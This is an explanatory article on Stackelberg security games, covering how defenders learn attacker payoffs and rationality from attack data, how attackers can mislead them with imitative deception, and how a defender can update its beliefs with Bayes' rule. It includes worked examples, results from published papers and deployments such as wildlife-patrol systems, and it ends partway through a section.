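# How a defender can allow for deceptive attackers when learning from attack data

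## What game are the defender and attacker playing, and how does the defender learn from attacks?

A security game is a mathematical model of a contest between a defender, who has too few guards or patrols to protect everything, and an attacker, who studies the protection and then picks a target. It belongs to game theory, the study of decisions whose results depend on what other people decide. Researchers have used security games to plan airport checkpoints, air marshal assignments and wildlife patrols. The defender usually doesn't know what the attacker wants or how carefully the attacker chooses, and the natural way to learn both is to study past attacks. An attacker who expects this can choose attacks that the defender will misread. In a small number of papers since about 2019, researchers have worked out what the attacker gains from this deception and how a defender can allow for it.

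### Targets, coverage and payoffs

The standard version is the Stackelberg security game, in which the defender moves first. The defender has m resources, such as guards, and n targets, with n larger than m. One resource is enough to protect one target. A fixed assignment would leave the same targets unprotected every day, so the defender assigns resources at random.

Only the lottery's coverage matters, meaning the probability cᵢ that the defender protects each target i. Each cᵢ lies between 0 and 1, and they add up to at most m. *Manipulating a Learning Defender and Ways to Counteract* (Gan, Guo and colleagues, 2019) points out that every coverage that meets these two conditions comes from some lottery over assignments. So with ten guards and fifty targets, the defender can choose fifty numbers instead of a probability for each of the more than ten billion ways to place the guards.

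The attacker watches for long enough to learn the coverage, though not where the guards will be on a particular day, and then attacks one target. If target i has no protection, the attacker gets a reward rᵢ and the defender a penalty Pᵢ. If it has protection, the attacker gets a penalty pᵢ and the defender a reward Rᵢ. (Capital letters stand for the defender's payoffs and small ones for the attacker's.) The expected utilities, meaning the average payoffs over the lottery, are then

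Defender: Uᵢ = cᵢRᵢ + (1 − cᵢ)Pᵢ

Attacker: uᵢ = (1 − cᵢ)rᵢ + cᵢpᵢ

The only general restriction is that the defender prefers a failed attack (Rᵢ > Pᵢ) and the attacker prefers a successful one (rᵢ > pᵢ). More coverage at a target therefore always helps the defender there and hurts the attacker. But the two sides may rank the targets differently. For example, a poacher may care about one species while the rangers care about several. The defender does not know the attacker's type, which is the full list of the attacker's rewards and penalties.

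### Two ways to choose a coverage

Suppose first that the defender knows the attacker's type. The defender can then predict the reply to any coverage and pick the coverage whose predicted reply is least harmful. The result is a strong Stackelberg equilibrium (SSE), the defender's best commitment when the attacker responds optimally and breaks ties in the defender's favour. The defender can usually make the attacker strictly prefer the favourable target by slightly reducing its coverage. To compute an SSE, the defender takes each of the n targets in turn, finds the best coverage that makes that target the attacker's best choice, and keeps the best of the n results. Each step is a linear program, a kind of optimisation problem that computers solve quickly.

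A defender who knows nothing about the attacker can still play the maximin strategy, the coverage that maximises the smallest of the Uᵢ and so gives the best guaranteed result. The defender does this by adding coverage wherever an attack would hurt most, until the exposed targets are equally bad to lose or the resources run out. The two solutions coincide in a zero-sum game, where one side's gain is the other's loss, because the attacker's favourite target is always the defender's worst.

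Gan and colleagues illustrate the difference with a game small enough to solve by hand. One guard protects two targets, A and B. A successful attack on either target gives the defender a payoff of −1. The attacker gets 3 for a successful attack on A and 1 for a successful attack on B. A failed attack gives both sides 0. In each cell below, the defender's payoff comes first.

| | Attack A | Attack B |
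|---|---|---|
| Guard at A | 0, 0 | −1, 1 |
| Guard at B | −1, 3 | 0, 0 |

Let c be the coverage of A, so that B gets 1 − c. The attacker expects 3(1 − c) from attacking A and c from attacking B, which are equal when c = 3/4. If the defender puts less than 3/4 on A, the attacker attacks A and the defender expects to lose 1 − c, which is more than 1/4. If the defender puts more than 3/4 on A, the attacker switches to B, which is seldom guarded, and the defender expects to lose more than 3/4. The best commitment is therefore (3/4, 1/4). The attacker is then indifferent, attacks A under the tie rule, and expects 3/4, while the defender expects −1/4.

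The defender minds losing A and B equally, so the maximin coverage is (1/2, 1/2), which yields an expected payoff of −1/2 whichever target the attacker picks. Knowing the attacker's type therefore halves the defender's expected loss, which is why the defender would want to learn from attacks.

### Learning what the attacker wants

The defender might not know two things, which researchers have mostly studied separately. One is the attacker's payoffs. To learn these, researchers usually assume that the attacker is perfectly rational and have the defender try a series of coverages, recording which target the attacker chooses each time.

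In the A/B game, this is a simple search. The defender tries some coverage c of A. An attack on A shows that c is below the tipping point, and an attack on B shows that it is above. By halving the remaining interval each time, the defender can locate the tipping point to within about a thousandth after ten trials. The defender can't distinguish payoffs of 3 and 1 from payoffs of 30 and 10, because both produce the same attacks, but this doesn't matter in practice because both call for the same coverage.

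With more targets, the possible coverages divide into regions according to which target is the attacker's best choice, and each trial shows which region the defender's coverage is in. *Calibrated Stackelberg Games* (2023) summarises the earlier algorithms built on this idea. The number of trials they need grows polynomially with the number of actions open to the two players, and only logarithmically with the precision the defender wants. For security games with n targets, *Learning in Stackelberg Games with Non-myopic Agents* (2022) reduced the number of trials from the order of n³ to roughly n, and its search still works when the attacker's replies are only nearly optimal.

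These savings matter outside the laboratory because a trial in a national park takes up all or part of a season's patrol plan. Kar, Fang and colleagues (2015) observe in *A Game of Thrones* that a round there can last weeks or months, with animals dying in the meantime.

### Learning how carefully the attacker chooses

The other unknown is the attacker's rationality. Kar and colleagues prefer to start with this unknown for wildlife and fisheries. They argue that animal or fish density gives a fair idea of what each location is worth to a poacher, whereas plenty of evidence shows that people do not reliably pick the best option.

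The common model of imperfect choice is quantal response, in which the attacker hits better targets more often but not always. The probability of an attack on target i is

qᵢ = e^(λuᵢ) / Σⱼ e^(λuⱼ)

where the sum runs over all targets. The parameter λ measures rationality. At λ = 0 the attacker picks at random, and as λ goes to infinity the attacker always picks the best target. In the A/B game with even coverage, A is worth 3/2 to the attacker and B is worth 1/2. The attacker then chooses A half the time at λ = 0, about 73% of the time at λ = 1 and about 95% of the time at λ = 3. Since λ multiplies the utilities, its size means something only relative to the payoff scale.

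The defender should choose a different coverage when the attacker chooses imperfectly. At the SSE coverage of (3/4, 1/4), both targets are worth the same to the attacker, so at any finite λ a quantal-response attacker splits evenly between them instead of breaking the tie in the defender's favour. The defender's expected loss rises to 1/2, no better than maximin. Against an attacker with λ = 3, the defender does best with coverage of about 0.64 on A, for an expected loss of about 0.42. In general, the defender picks the coverage that maximises the sum of qᵢUᵢ over all targets. Because this sum can have many local maxima, Yang, Kiekintveld and colleagues (2013), in *Improving resource allocation strategies against human adversaries in security games*, ran a local search from 300 random starting points and kept the best result.

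To estimate λ, the defender asks which value makes the recorded attacks most probable, a method that statisticians call maximum likelihood. Suppose the defender has seen N attacks under a known coverage, Nᵢ of them on target i. The logarithm of their probability is

log L(λ) = λ Σᵢ Nᵢuᵢ − N log Σᵢ e^(λuᵢ)

At the best λ, the slope of this expression is zero, which means that the average utility the model predicts for the attacker equals the average over the recorded attacks. Yang and colleagues prove that the expression is concave, so it has a single peak that a computer can find easily. In the A/B game with even coverage, 75 attacks on A out of 100 give λ = ln(75/25), or about 1.1, and an even split gives λ = 0. The same hundred attacks under the SSE coverage would give no information about λ, because both targets would be equally good for the attacker. How much the defender learns therefore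 depends on the recorded coverages as well as the number of attacks.

Yang and colleagues fitted the model to human players' choices. They built an online game with three guards and eight gates, based on the eight terminals of Los Angeles International Airport, and showed players the coverage, reward and penalty at every gate. They estimated λ = 0.55 from 80 players, who each played 35 versions of the game. Data from an earlier experiment by other researchers gave 0.76. With new players, coverages computed from either estimate earned the defender significantly more than maximin in all seven payoff structures tested, and significantly more than the strategy for a perfectly rational attacker in six of them.

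The model predicts how a group of players will spread across the gates much better than it predicts one player's choice. On new data, the gate it rated most likely was the wrong one for about two thirds of players, a miss rate no lower than that of the perfect-rationality model. Its advantage over that model was in predicting the spread, which is what a defender facing many attackers needs.

Kar and colleagues found that learning can also go badly when nobody is trying to interfere with it. Their players acted as poachers in a park of 25 cells with nine rangers, over five rounds spread across weeks. The researchers used a richer version of quantal response, which replaces the attacker's expected utility with a weighted sum of features such as coverage, reward and penalty and fits the weights by maximum likelihood. They had no data for the first round, so they played maximin. In the second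 round, every existing model they tested did significantly worse than maximin. With one model, the defender averaged −5.26, compared with −0.18 for maximin. The researchers attribute this to the narrow range of coverages that players had faced by then. Players also adapted between rounds. About 75% attacked a similar target in the next round after a success, compared with 52% after a failure. The researchers' own model accounts for both the narrow range of coverages and the adaptation, and it did better than the others.

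### Where defenders have used these models

The first systems were used in transport security. The best known is ARMOR, at Los Angeles International Airport, and Yang and colleagues also list IRIS, GUARDS and PROTECT. In 2019, Gan and colleagues wrote that the airport, the US Coast Guard and the Federal Air Marshal Service were using systems of this family. The early systems typically modeled attackers as perfectly rational, so they did not rely on estimates of λ.

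Wildlife protection is the main case where defenders learn from attacks, because poaching is frequent and rangers build up years of records of the snares they find. The Protection Assistant for Wildlife Security, or PAWS, began with the weighted form of quantal response. Kong, Wang and colleagues (2025) report in *Generative AI Against Poaching* that researchers then moved to ensembles of decision trees, which were faster and more accurate than a more complex behavioural model. They also report that researchers tested the predictions in the field for one month and five months, and later added other statistical methods. According to Harvard SEAS's *Outsmarting poachers* (2019), PAWS divides a park into squares one kilometre across and rates each as high, medium or low risk.

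PAWS's risk forecasts are more widely used than its patrol plans. Rangers get PAWS through SMART, a widely used program for recording patrols. Mongabay's *Where to patrol next* (2020) reported that the next version of SMART would include the risk maps, but that the feature that recommends patrols was not ready. Rangers follow clues such as trampled grass and seldom keep to a prescribed path. SMART, which runs at 1,200 sites, is merging with a rival platform, EarthRanger, into a single product named SERCA, according to Mongabay's *Flagship conservation platforms SMART and EarthRanger join forces in new tech partnership* (2026). The Wildlife Conservation Society offers support for PAWS alongside SMART on an undated page, *Patrolling LEM*.

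Most newer work is still at the planning stage. Kong and colleagues tested their forecasting method on past records from two Ugandan parks and propose field pilots. *Improving Community-Participated Patrol for Anti-Poaching* (2024) compares current patrols in a tiger reserve in Northeast China with a computed optimum across 21 regions. The team plans to work with the local forest bureau on changing the patrols.

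Kong and colleagues also note that rangers miss well-hidden snares, so a square with no finds may still hold some. They add that conditions change so fast that only about the last three years of records are useful. Their method corrects for missed snares by estimating the chance of detection separately from the chance of poaching, but it doesn't correct for poachers who set snares to influence the forecast.

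### How researchers generate test games

Researchers cannot easily tell from field data how a strategy would fare against a deceptive attacker, because nobody knows which attackers were deceptive. They therefore test their algorithms on many random games, mainly varying how far the two sides' interests conflict.

Gan and colleagues draw all payoffs at random and then move the attacker's payoffs towards their zero-sum values. In a zero-sum game, the attacker's reward at each target equals the defender's loss there, and the attacker's penalty equals the defender's gain with the sign reversed. An attacker's random payoff x with zero-sum counterpart y becomes (1 − ρ)x + ρy. Suppose the defender's loss at a target is 4 and the attacker's randomly drawn reward there is 8. The attacker's reward is then 8 at ρ = 0, 6 at ρ = 1/2, and 4 at ρ = 1.

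*Decoding the Imitation Security Game* (Nguyen, Vu and colleagues, 2020) generates games with GAMUT, a standard generator, using rewards between 1 and 10 and penalties between −10 and −1. It varies the covariance between the players' payoffs from 0, for unrelated payoffs, to −1, for a zero-sum game. This scale has the opposite sign to the other paper's ρ, so a covariance near −1 corresponds to a ρ near 1. Both papers average over many games, at least 50 in the first and 100 in the second, typically with one resource for every five targets or a little more.

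Averages of this kind reflect how the games were generated, and real payoffs have more structure. For instance, in the poaching game of Kar and colleagues, a poacher's reward is the animal density minus a penalty for distance, while the rangers lose the full density, which puts the game somewhere between the two extremes. Yang and colleagues note that the deployed security games were not zero-sum either. The middle of the scale probably deserves the most attention, although no one has measured where a given park or airport falls on it.

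### The honesty assumption

A defender does not have to learn from attacks. Gan and colleagues mention methods that need only a range for each of the attacker's payoffs, or a probability for each attacker type, and an attacker cannot manipulate data that the defender never collects. But these methods produce weaker strategies. In the A/B game, a defender who plays maximin gets 1/4 less per attack than one who has learned an honest attacker's payoffs.

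The alternative is to learn from the attacks and then play the best strategy against the attacker inferred from them. A defender who does this without further precautions is a face-value defender. When searching for the attacker's payoffs, this defender takes an attack on A as proof that A was the better target at that coverage. When estimating λ, the defender treats each attack as a draw from the quantal response formula. That formula allows for random mistakes, but not for an attacker who passes over the better target now so that the defender will guard it less later.

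Gan and colleagues and Nguyen and colleagues both point out that the earlier learning methods depend on the assumption that the attacker does not choose attacks to influence what the defender learns. The experiments with human players hardly test this assumption. Yang and colleagues told players nothing about their results until the end, and Kar and colleagues pooled the choices of about 40 people before computing the next coverage, so no single player had much to gain by misleading the defender. But a poaching gang that works the same park for years, or any attacker responsible for most of the attack data, can profit by acting as if it had different payoffs or a lower λ than it really has.

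## How does misleading the defender pay, and what does the defender lose?

An attacker can mislead a defender who takes attack data at face value by choosing false preferences and attacking exactly as someone with those preferences would. Gan, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Imitative Follower Deception in Stackelberg Games*, call this imitative deception and expect it to be the most common kind in practice because it is the simplest. The defender can't detect it from the attacks alone, since an honest attacker with those preferences would attack the same way. The attacker can fake either its payoffs or its rationality λ.

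In the basic models, a single attacker produces all the attack data, knows how the defender learns, and keeps up the false behaviour after learning ends. Gan and colleagues also leave out what the two sides gain or lose during learning, because they expect learning to be quick and the defender to play the learned coverage for many rounds afterwards. They can therefore treat learning as a single step in which the attacker reports a type, true or false.

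### A false payoff in the A/B game

In the A/B game, where a successful attack is worth 3 on A and 1 on B, an honest attacker's tipping point is a coverage of 3/4 on A. Suppose the attacker instead pretends to get only 1 from A. It then attacks A when A has less than half the coverage and B when A has more. The defender therefore finds a tipping point of 1/2 and commits to (1/2, 1/2).

| | Coverage of A and B | Attacker's utility | Defender's utility |
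|---|---|---|---|
| Honest attacker | 3/4, 1/4 | 3/4 | −1/4 |
| Attacker pretends that A is worth 1 | 1/2, 1/2 | 3/2 | −1/2 |

At the new coverage, an attacker who really valued both targets at 1 would be indifferent between them. The real attacker can therefore attack A, which it prefers, and still act consistently with those values. The attacker's utility and the defender's expected loss both double.

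The attacker loses little by lying during the search. Whenever the defender tries a coverage c of A between 1/2 and 3/4, the attacker has to attack B although A is better, and so loses 3(1 − c) − c = 3 − 4c, which is never more than 1. Once learning is over, the attacker gains an extra 3/4 per round, so it would recover even ten losses of 1 within 14 rounds.

The attacker can also understate A's value too much. If it pretends that A is worth only 1/2, the tipping point falls to 1/3, and the defender covers A with probability 1/3 and B with probability 2/3. The defender now prefers an attack on B, because it expects to lose 1/3 there and 2/3 on A. Ties are broken in the defender's favor, so the attacker has to attack B to keep up the pretense, and it gets only 1/3. The lowest coverage of A that the attacker can obtain while still being free to attack A is 1/2.

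### Why the best lie leads to maximin

The defender's coverage after the lie, (1/2, 1/2), is its maximin strategy. Gan and colleagues prove that in any security game, whatever the attacker's true payoffs, one of the attacker's best lies about them leads the defender to play a maximin strategy. The defender could have computed that strategy from its own payoffs, without observing any attacks.

The proof starts from what the defender can guarantee. Call its maximin utility ū. A face-value defender picks the best coverage against the type it has learned. The maximin coverage is always among the options, so the defender expects at least ū. Because the attacker keeps up the act, the defender gets what it expects. The attacked target t must therefore have enough coverage to give the defender ū there:

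cₜ ≥ max{0, (ū − Pₜ) / (Rₜ − Pₜ)}

where Rₜ and Pₜ are the defender's payoffs for a failed and a successful attack on t. More coverage hurts the attacker, so the most it can hope for at t is its utility when the coverage is at this minimum. In the A/B game, ū is −1/2 and the minimum is 1/2 for each target.

The defender can give every target exactly its minimum coverage, and doing so is a maximin strategy. The attacker then faces the lowest possible coverage at every target at once and can attack the one it truly prefers, so no lie can do better than one that induces this strategy. The attacker can usually induce it by posing as a zero-sum attacker, one who values each target at exactly what the defender would lose there. It may have to adjust its false payoffs if the maximin strategy leaves its favourite target uncovered.

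Gan and colleagues also prove a stronger version for games in which the maximin strategy gives every target some but not full coverage. In these games, every best lie leads to the maximin strategy, and posing as the exact zero-sum type is one of the best lies. Even if the defender can rule out many types, the attacker can still use this lie as long as the zero-sum type remains believable. It usually does in a security game, because a defender expects the attacker's interests to oppose its own.

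Gan and colleagues call the condition mild, arguing that a defender would seldom leave a target completely unprotected or be able to protect one fully. This seems optimistic for games with many targets and few guards. If the defender's rewards are spread evenly between 1 and 10 and its penalties between −10 and −1, with one guard for every five targets, the maximin strategy leaves about a quarter of the targets uncovered. The basic theorem still holds in such games, but the stronger version does not apply.

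### Which outcomes a lie can produce

Nguyen and Xu (2019), in *Imitative Attacker Deception in Stackelberg Security Games*, prove the maximin result in a different way that also shows everything else a lie could achieve. They first characterize the SSEs of a security game. By definition, the attacked target is one of the attacker's best choices and the best of those for the defender. They add the conditions that the defender wastes no coverage on a target that isn't among the attacker's best choices, and that the defender either uses all its resources or fully covers one of those best choices. Up to interchangeable solutions with the same utilities, these conditions are necessary and sufficient for an SSE.

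The attacked target must therefore be at least as good for the defender as every covered target. Nguyen and Xu call such a combination of coverage and target "consistent", and they prove that the attacker can induce any consistent combination that also meets the condition on resources. The attacker can do so by pretending to have a reward of 2 and a penalty of 2 − 1/cⱼ at each covered target j, which makes its pretended utility there exactly 1. At each uncovered target, it pretends to have a reward of 1 if it means to attack that target and 0 otherwise.

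Their example has three targets and one guard.

| | Target 1 | Target 2 | Target 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defender, failed attack | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Defender, successful attack | −3 | −2 | 0 |
| Attacker, successful attack | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Attacker, failed attack | −3 | −1 | −1 |

Against an honest attacker, the defender covers each target with probability 1/3. The attacker is then indifferent among the targets and attacks target 3, and both sides get 1/3. The attacker's best lie leads the defender to cover targets 1, 2 and 3 with probabilities 2/3, 1/3 and 0. The attacker then attacks the unguarded target 3 and gets 1, while the defender gets 0. The attacker would get 2 if target 1 were unguarded instead. No lie can bring that about, because the defender loses most at target 1 and would always do better by moving some coverage there.

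Here the maximin strategy leaves target 3 uncovered, and the attacker gains nothing by posing as the exact zero-sum type. A zero-sum attacker would get 1/3 from either of the first two targets and 0 from target 3, so it would never attack target 3. Someone imitating it would have to attack target 1 or 2 and would really get at most 1/3, no more than by being honest. The successful lie is zero-sum except at target 3, where the attacker pretends to have a reward of 1/3 instead of 0. Nguyen and Xu state that the exact zero-sum pose is always a best lie when it is available, but their example shows that this holds only under the condition from Gan and colleagues' stronger theorem.

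The result about the maximin strategy depends on the structure of security games. Nguyen and Xu show this with the "battle of the sexes", in which two people want to spend the evening together but the leader prefers opera and the follower prefers basketball. An honest follower goes to the opera and gets a payoff of 1. A follower who poses as a zero-sum opponent gets 4/3, but one who pretends to prefer basketball whatever the leader does gets 2.

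The limit on the leader's loss is more general. In *Optimally Deceiving a Learning Leader in Stackelberg Games*, Birmpas, Gan and colleagues (2020) prove that a follower that can choose any false payoffs can induce an outcome if and only if the leader gets at least its maximin utility. The lie works like a threat, because the follower appears ready to answer more ambitious commitments with replies that hurt the leader, so the leader settles for the outcome the follower wants. The replies also have to fit some possible set of payoffs, or the leader might notice that something is wrong. They also show that the follower can always compute such payoffs quickly, and that for an arbitrarily small sacrifice it can make the desired outcome the leader's only SSE.

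### How much the defender loses

When the attacker can pose as any type and the maximin strategy gives every target some coverage, deception costs the defender exactly the gain that honest data would have brought, which is 1/4 per attack in the A/B game. The defender does no worse than if it had ignored the data and played maximin from the start.

But maximin is a low standard for a defender who knows something about the attacker in advance. Gan, Xu and colleagues give an example with two kinds of poacher and two conservation areas. The rangers can patrol only one area at a time. Wildlife prices change over the year. When they are high, a poacher gets 3 from a successful raid on area 1 and 1/3 from a successful raid on area 2. At other times, a poacher gets 1 from a successful raid on either. A poacher always gets −1 from a failed raid. The rangers get 1 for stopping a raid on area 1, 0.99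 for stopping a raid on area 2, and −1 for a successful raid on either. They know the two kinds of season are equally likely, but not which one they are in.

If poachers are honest, the rangers patrol area 1 three quarters of the time in high-price seasons, for a payoff of 1/2, and divide their time evenly in other seasons, for a payoff of 0. An honest poacher gets 0 in a high-price season, but one who acts as if prices were normal gets 1 and leaves the rangers with 0. The rangers' average payoff then falls from 1/4 to 0, which they could have had without any data by dividing their time evenly all year.

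In general Stackelberg games, a leader who takes the data at face value can do much worse than one who learns nothing. Suppose the leader gets 1 if both players choose their first action, a tiny amount ε if both choose their second, and 0 otherwise. Half of all followers always prefer their own first action and half their own second, but both kinds do better when the leader chooses its second. The first kind therefore imitates the second, so the leader chooses its second action and gets ε from everyone. The leader would have averaged 1/2 by ignoring the data and always choosing its first action. Gan, Xu and colleagues point out that the ratio between these two payoffs can be arbitrarily large.

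They also show that a leader can gain from being deceived. In the prisoner's dilemma, both players do better if both cooperate than if both defect, but each does better by defecting whatever the other does. If the leader commits first, an honest follower defects whatever the commitment, so the leader defects too and both get −2. A follower who convincingly pretends to enjoy mutual cooperation persuades the leader to cooperate, and if the follower keeps up the pretence by cooperating too, both get −1. The maximin lie in a security game can't help the defender this way, because the attacker ends up attacking the target it truly prefers under the resulting coverage. The defender could have had the same outcome by committing to that coverage against an honest attacker, so its best commitment against an honest attacker is at least as good.

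Simulations of security games give mixed results on the defender's typical loss. Nguyen and Xu tested attackers who could misstate each payoff only within an interval of size 1 or 2, in games with payoffs of up to 10 in size. They averaged the results across 250 random games for each setting and found significant gains for the attacker and losses for the defender. Both grew with the size of the interval and with the share of targets the attacker could lie about. The growth slowed as that share rose, so lying about a few targets already brought much of the benefit.

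An attacker under such limits has to search for its best lie. For each target, Nguyen and Xu's method finds the lowest coverage that any permitted lie could produce there. Each search is a mixed-integer linear program, a linear program in which some variables must be whole numbers. The running time grows exponentially with the number of targets, but a game with 160 targets took under eight minutes.

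Gan and colleagues instead gave the attacker a list of 100 randomly generated types to choose from. They measured what share of its utility against an honest attacker the defender kept against the worst type. With purely random lists, the defender lost very little by taking the data at face value. When they added the zero-sum type to every list, the loss became large. The measure may explain part of the difference from Nguyen and Xu, because Gan and colleagues first shift all payoffs to be non-negative, which pushes ratios towards 1. But they used the same measure with and without the zero-sum type, so it does not explain why adding that type increased the loss. The most important factor seems to be whether the attacker has a suitable type to imitate, and a list of 100 random types seldom includes one.

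The defender's loss also depends on how much manipulation the attacker is capable of. *Learning under Bounded Manipulation for Quadratic Incentive Design* (Güçlü, Bose and Başar, 2026) studies this in a different setting, where a leader sets incentives for a follower over T rounds and learns the follower's type from noisy observations of its actions. The follower has a manipulation budget, which limits the total squared difference between its actions and its honest best replies. The leader's unavoidable extra loss grows in proportion to this budget, up to a maximum proportional to T, and is at least of the order of log T because of the noise. With a fixed budget, the average extra loss per round therefore approaches zero as T grows, but it does not if the budget grows in proportion to T. The paper also constructs a case in which a little manipulation helps the leader by offsetting a bias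 in the leader's learning rule.

### A false level of rationality

When the defender knows the attacker's payoffs and uses the attacks only to estimate λ, the attacker can pretend to be more careless than it is. Nguyen and colleagues illustrate this with one guard and two targets. The defender's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | Attack target 1 | Attack target 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Guard at target 1 | 10, 1 | −100, 0 |
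| Guard at target 2 | −20, 10 | 1, −1 |

A rational attacker always attacks target 1, because even a failed attack there is worth more to it than a successful attack on target 2. The defender can therefore keep its guard at target 1 and ignore the enormous loss it would suffer from an attack on target 2. The defender gets 10 and the attacker gets 1.

Now suppose the attacker picks its targets by tossing a coin, and the defender learns that λ = 0. Leaving the guard at target 1 would give the defender an average of −45, because half of the attacks would hit target 2. The defender's best option is to move the guard to target 2, which gives it an average of (−20 + 1)/2 = −9.5. The attacker then averages (10 − 1)/2 = 4.5. Half of its attacks go to a target it doesn't want, but target 1 is unguarded whenever it attacks there.

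The attacker does better by imitating λ = 0.09 than by attacking completely at random. The defender still does best by keeping the guard at target 2, and the attacker hits target 1 about 73% of the time. The attacker then gets about 7.0, and the defender about −14.3. Imitating a much higher λ would weaken the deception, because the defender would start moving coverage back to target 1.

The defender's maximin utility, ū, limits its loss here too. The maximin coverage gives the defender at least ū whichever target is attacked, and therefore against any mixture of attacks. A defender who plays its best reply to the learned λ does at least as well. In this game, the maximin strategy guards target 1 about 16% of the time and guarantees the defender a utility of about −15.2. An attacker who pretends that λ = 0.09 therefore holds the defender close to the lowest utility that a consistent deception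 can cause.

To find a good lie in larger games, Nguyen and colleagues tried values of λ from 0 to 10 in steps of 0.2. For each value, they computed the coverage that a face-value defender would choose and the attacker's resulting utility, then kept the value that gave the attacker the highest utility. They also tried replacing the defender's optimisation with the conditions that an optimal coverage must satisfy. This worked less well because coverages that are only locally optimal also satisfy those conditions, so the method can tune the lie to a coverage that the defender would not choose.

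In random games with 20 to 100 targets, deception significantly raised the attacker's utility and lowered the defender's. Extra guards helped the defender about as much against a deceptive attacker as against an honest one, so the loss from deception barely changed. The attacker usually did best by faking a low λ when the two sides' payoffs were unrelated, and a higher one as the game came closer to zero-sum. As a remedy, Nguyen and colleagues propose that the defender decide in advance how to respond to each λ it might learn.

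### Attackers with exactly opposed interests

Posing as a zero-sum attacker is often the best lie about payoffs, but a real zero-sum attacker gains nothing by lying. Nguyen and Xu show this for false payoffs, and Nguyen and colleagues show it for false rationality. Both results follow from the guarantee that a defender who takes the attack data at face value gets at least ū, whatever pretence the attacker keeps up. In a zero-sum game the attacker therefore gets at most −ū, which it would also get by being honest, because the defender would then play maximin.

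For false rationality, the attacker is worse off in a second way, since imitating a low λ means sometimes attacking targets it knows to be worse. In other games, coverage that is better for the attacker can outweigh this loss. In a zero-sum game, whatever λ the defender has learned, it chooses the coverage that minimizes the attacker's average result, so nothing offsets the loss.

An attacker with other interests gains by pretending to be zero-sum because the maximin strategy allocates coverage according to what the defender fears losing. The attacker can then look for a target that it values highly and the defender covers lightly, which in the A/B game is A. There are fewer such targets when the two sides rank the targets more similarly, and in the simulations of Nguyen and colleagues the attacker's gain from faking its λ shrinks accordingly.

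### What happens if the attacker drops the act

Everything above assumes that the attacker keeps up its pretense after the defender stops learning. Gan and colleagues acknowledge that the attacker might do better by returning to its true behavior, but they leave this out because the switch would alert the defender and complicate the rest of the game.

The assumption makes no difference if the attacker tells the best lie about payoffs, because it already attacks its true favourite under the learned coverage and would gain nothing by switching. But an attacker who plans to switch can tell a different lie. In the A/B game, it could behave as if A were almost worthless and attack B at nearly every coverage. The defender would then put almost all of its coverage on B. The attacker earns next to nothing while it pretends, but it can then attack A, which is practically unguarded, for a utility of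 nearly 3. The defender gets nearly −1, which is twice its maximin loss.

The same thing can happen with false rationality. Once the random attacker has drawn the guard to target 2, it can attack target 1 every time. It then gets 10 instead of 4.5, and the defender gets −20 instead of −9.5, well below the −15.2 that maximin guarantees. The limit on the defender's loss therefore holds only while the attacker keeps up the deception.

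Whether the attacker gains from the switch depends on how soon the defender notices and what it does next. Poachers who set snares all year would give themselves away quickly, but an attacker who needs only one success, for example at an airport, has little reason to care about being noticed. The threat that the defender will fall back on its maximin strategy is not much of a deterrent either. In the A/B game, that strategy would give the attacker 3/2 per round from then on, as much as the attacker could have got from the best lie it could keep up.

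Some later models allow the attacker to change its behaviour. In Nguyen, Sinha and He (2021), *Partial Adversarial Behavior Deception in Security Games*, the deceptive attacker manipulates its attacks only while the defender is learning, then attacks whichever target is best for it. *Online Learning in Stackelberg Security Games with Time-Varying Attack Intensities* (2026) gives an example in which an adversary changes the attacker type from round to round. In that example, a defender who relies on the past frequencies of each type keeps preparing for the wrong one, and its total loss grows in proportion to the number of rounds.

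## How should the defender update its beliefs when any attack may be meant to mislead?

In the models described so far, the defender learns in a single step, but real attacks arrive one at a time. Each attack brings the attacker an immediate gain or loss and also affects what the defender believes, and therefore protects, in later rounds. A defender who suspects deception can still learn from such a sequence, but for each attack it has to work out how likely each type of attacker would have been to choose that target, whether from a real preference or to mislead.

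*Deception in Finitely Repeated Security Games* (Nguyen, Wang and colleagues, 2019) treats this problem as a game of several rounds and computes strategies for the defender and the attacker.

### A repeated game with a hidden type

The game lasts for a fixed number of rounds, T. The attacker's type is drawn at random from a finite list at the start and never changes. The attacker knows its type. The defender knows the list, each type's payoffs, and a prior, meaning the probability of each type before any attack. The defender's own payoffs don't depend on the attacker's type.

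In each round, the defender assigns its guards, usually at random, and at the same time the attacker picks a target without seeing the coverage. This differs from a Stackelberg security game, in which the attacker sees the coverage first. The attacker can still predict the coverage by reasoning about what the defender will do, but the defender can no longer gain by committing to it. After each round, both sides see where the guards stood and which target the attacker chose.

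Each side wants the highest total payoff over all T rounds. An honest attacker, which the paper calls myopic, picks the best target in the current round and ignores the effect on later rounds. A lie is an attack on any other target. It lowers the attacker's payoff in the current round, so it is worthwhile only if the resulting change in the defender's later coverage gains the attacker more than it lost. In the last round there is no later coverage to influence, so every type of attacker attacks honestly.

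The last round is therefore the place to start the calculation. Write h for the attacks so far, y(i | h) for the probability that a given type attacks target i next, and u(i | h) for that type's expected payoff there. The type's total expected utility from this point on is

V(h) = Σᵢ y(i | h) [u(i | h) + V(h, i)]

where (h, i) is the same record with an attack on i added, and V is zero once the game is over. Working backwards, the values for the last round go into the calculation for the round before it, and so on to the first. The defender's total has the same form, averaged over the types according to its current belief.

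### Updating on one attack, and on several

The defender forms that belief with Bayes' rule. After attacks on targets i₁, i₂ and so on, the probability of a type is proportional to

prior of the type × y(i₁) × y(i₂ | i₁) × …

where each y is the probability that this type would have made that attack, given the attacks before it. A face-value defender uses the same rule but fills in the probabilities for an honest attacker.

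Suppose that two types are equally likely, that type 1 prefers target A and type 2 prefers target B, and that the defender sees an attack on B. A face-value defender assumes that type 1 would never attack B, so it becomes certain that it faces type 2. A deception-aware defender might expect type 1 to attack B with probability 0.4 in order to pass for type 2. If type 2 always attacks B, the aware defender's belief is

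P(type 2 | B) = (0.5 × 1) / (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.4) ≈ 0.71

The attack is still evidence for type 2, but weaker. An attack on A would still rule out type 2, because in this example type 2 never attacks A.

If attacks on B continue, the defender's belief depends on whether a type-1 attacker decides to lie each round or once for the whole game. If it decides independently each round, lying with probability 0.4, the probability of type 2 rises to 0.86 after two attacks on B and 0.99 after five, since a type-1 attacker would probably have attacked A by then. If it decides before the first round whether to pose as type 2 throughout, the probability stays at 0.71 however many attacks on B follow. This is why the model lets each attack probability depend on the earlier attacks. A defender who wrongly treats the lies as independent ends up almost as overconfident as one who takes every attack at face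 value, though it takes a few more rounds.

### Where the probability of a lie comes from

The example assumed the figure of 0.4, but in practice the defender has to derive it from the attacker's incentives. Those incentives depend on how strongly the defender will react to an attack, and the right reaction depends on how often the attacker lies.

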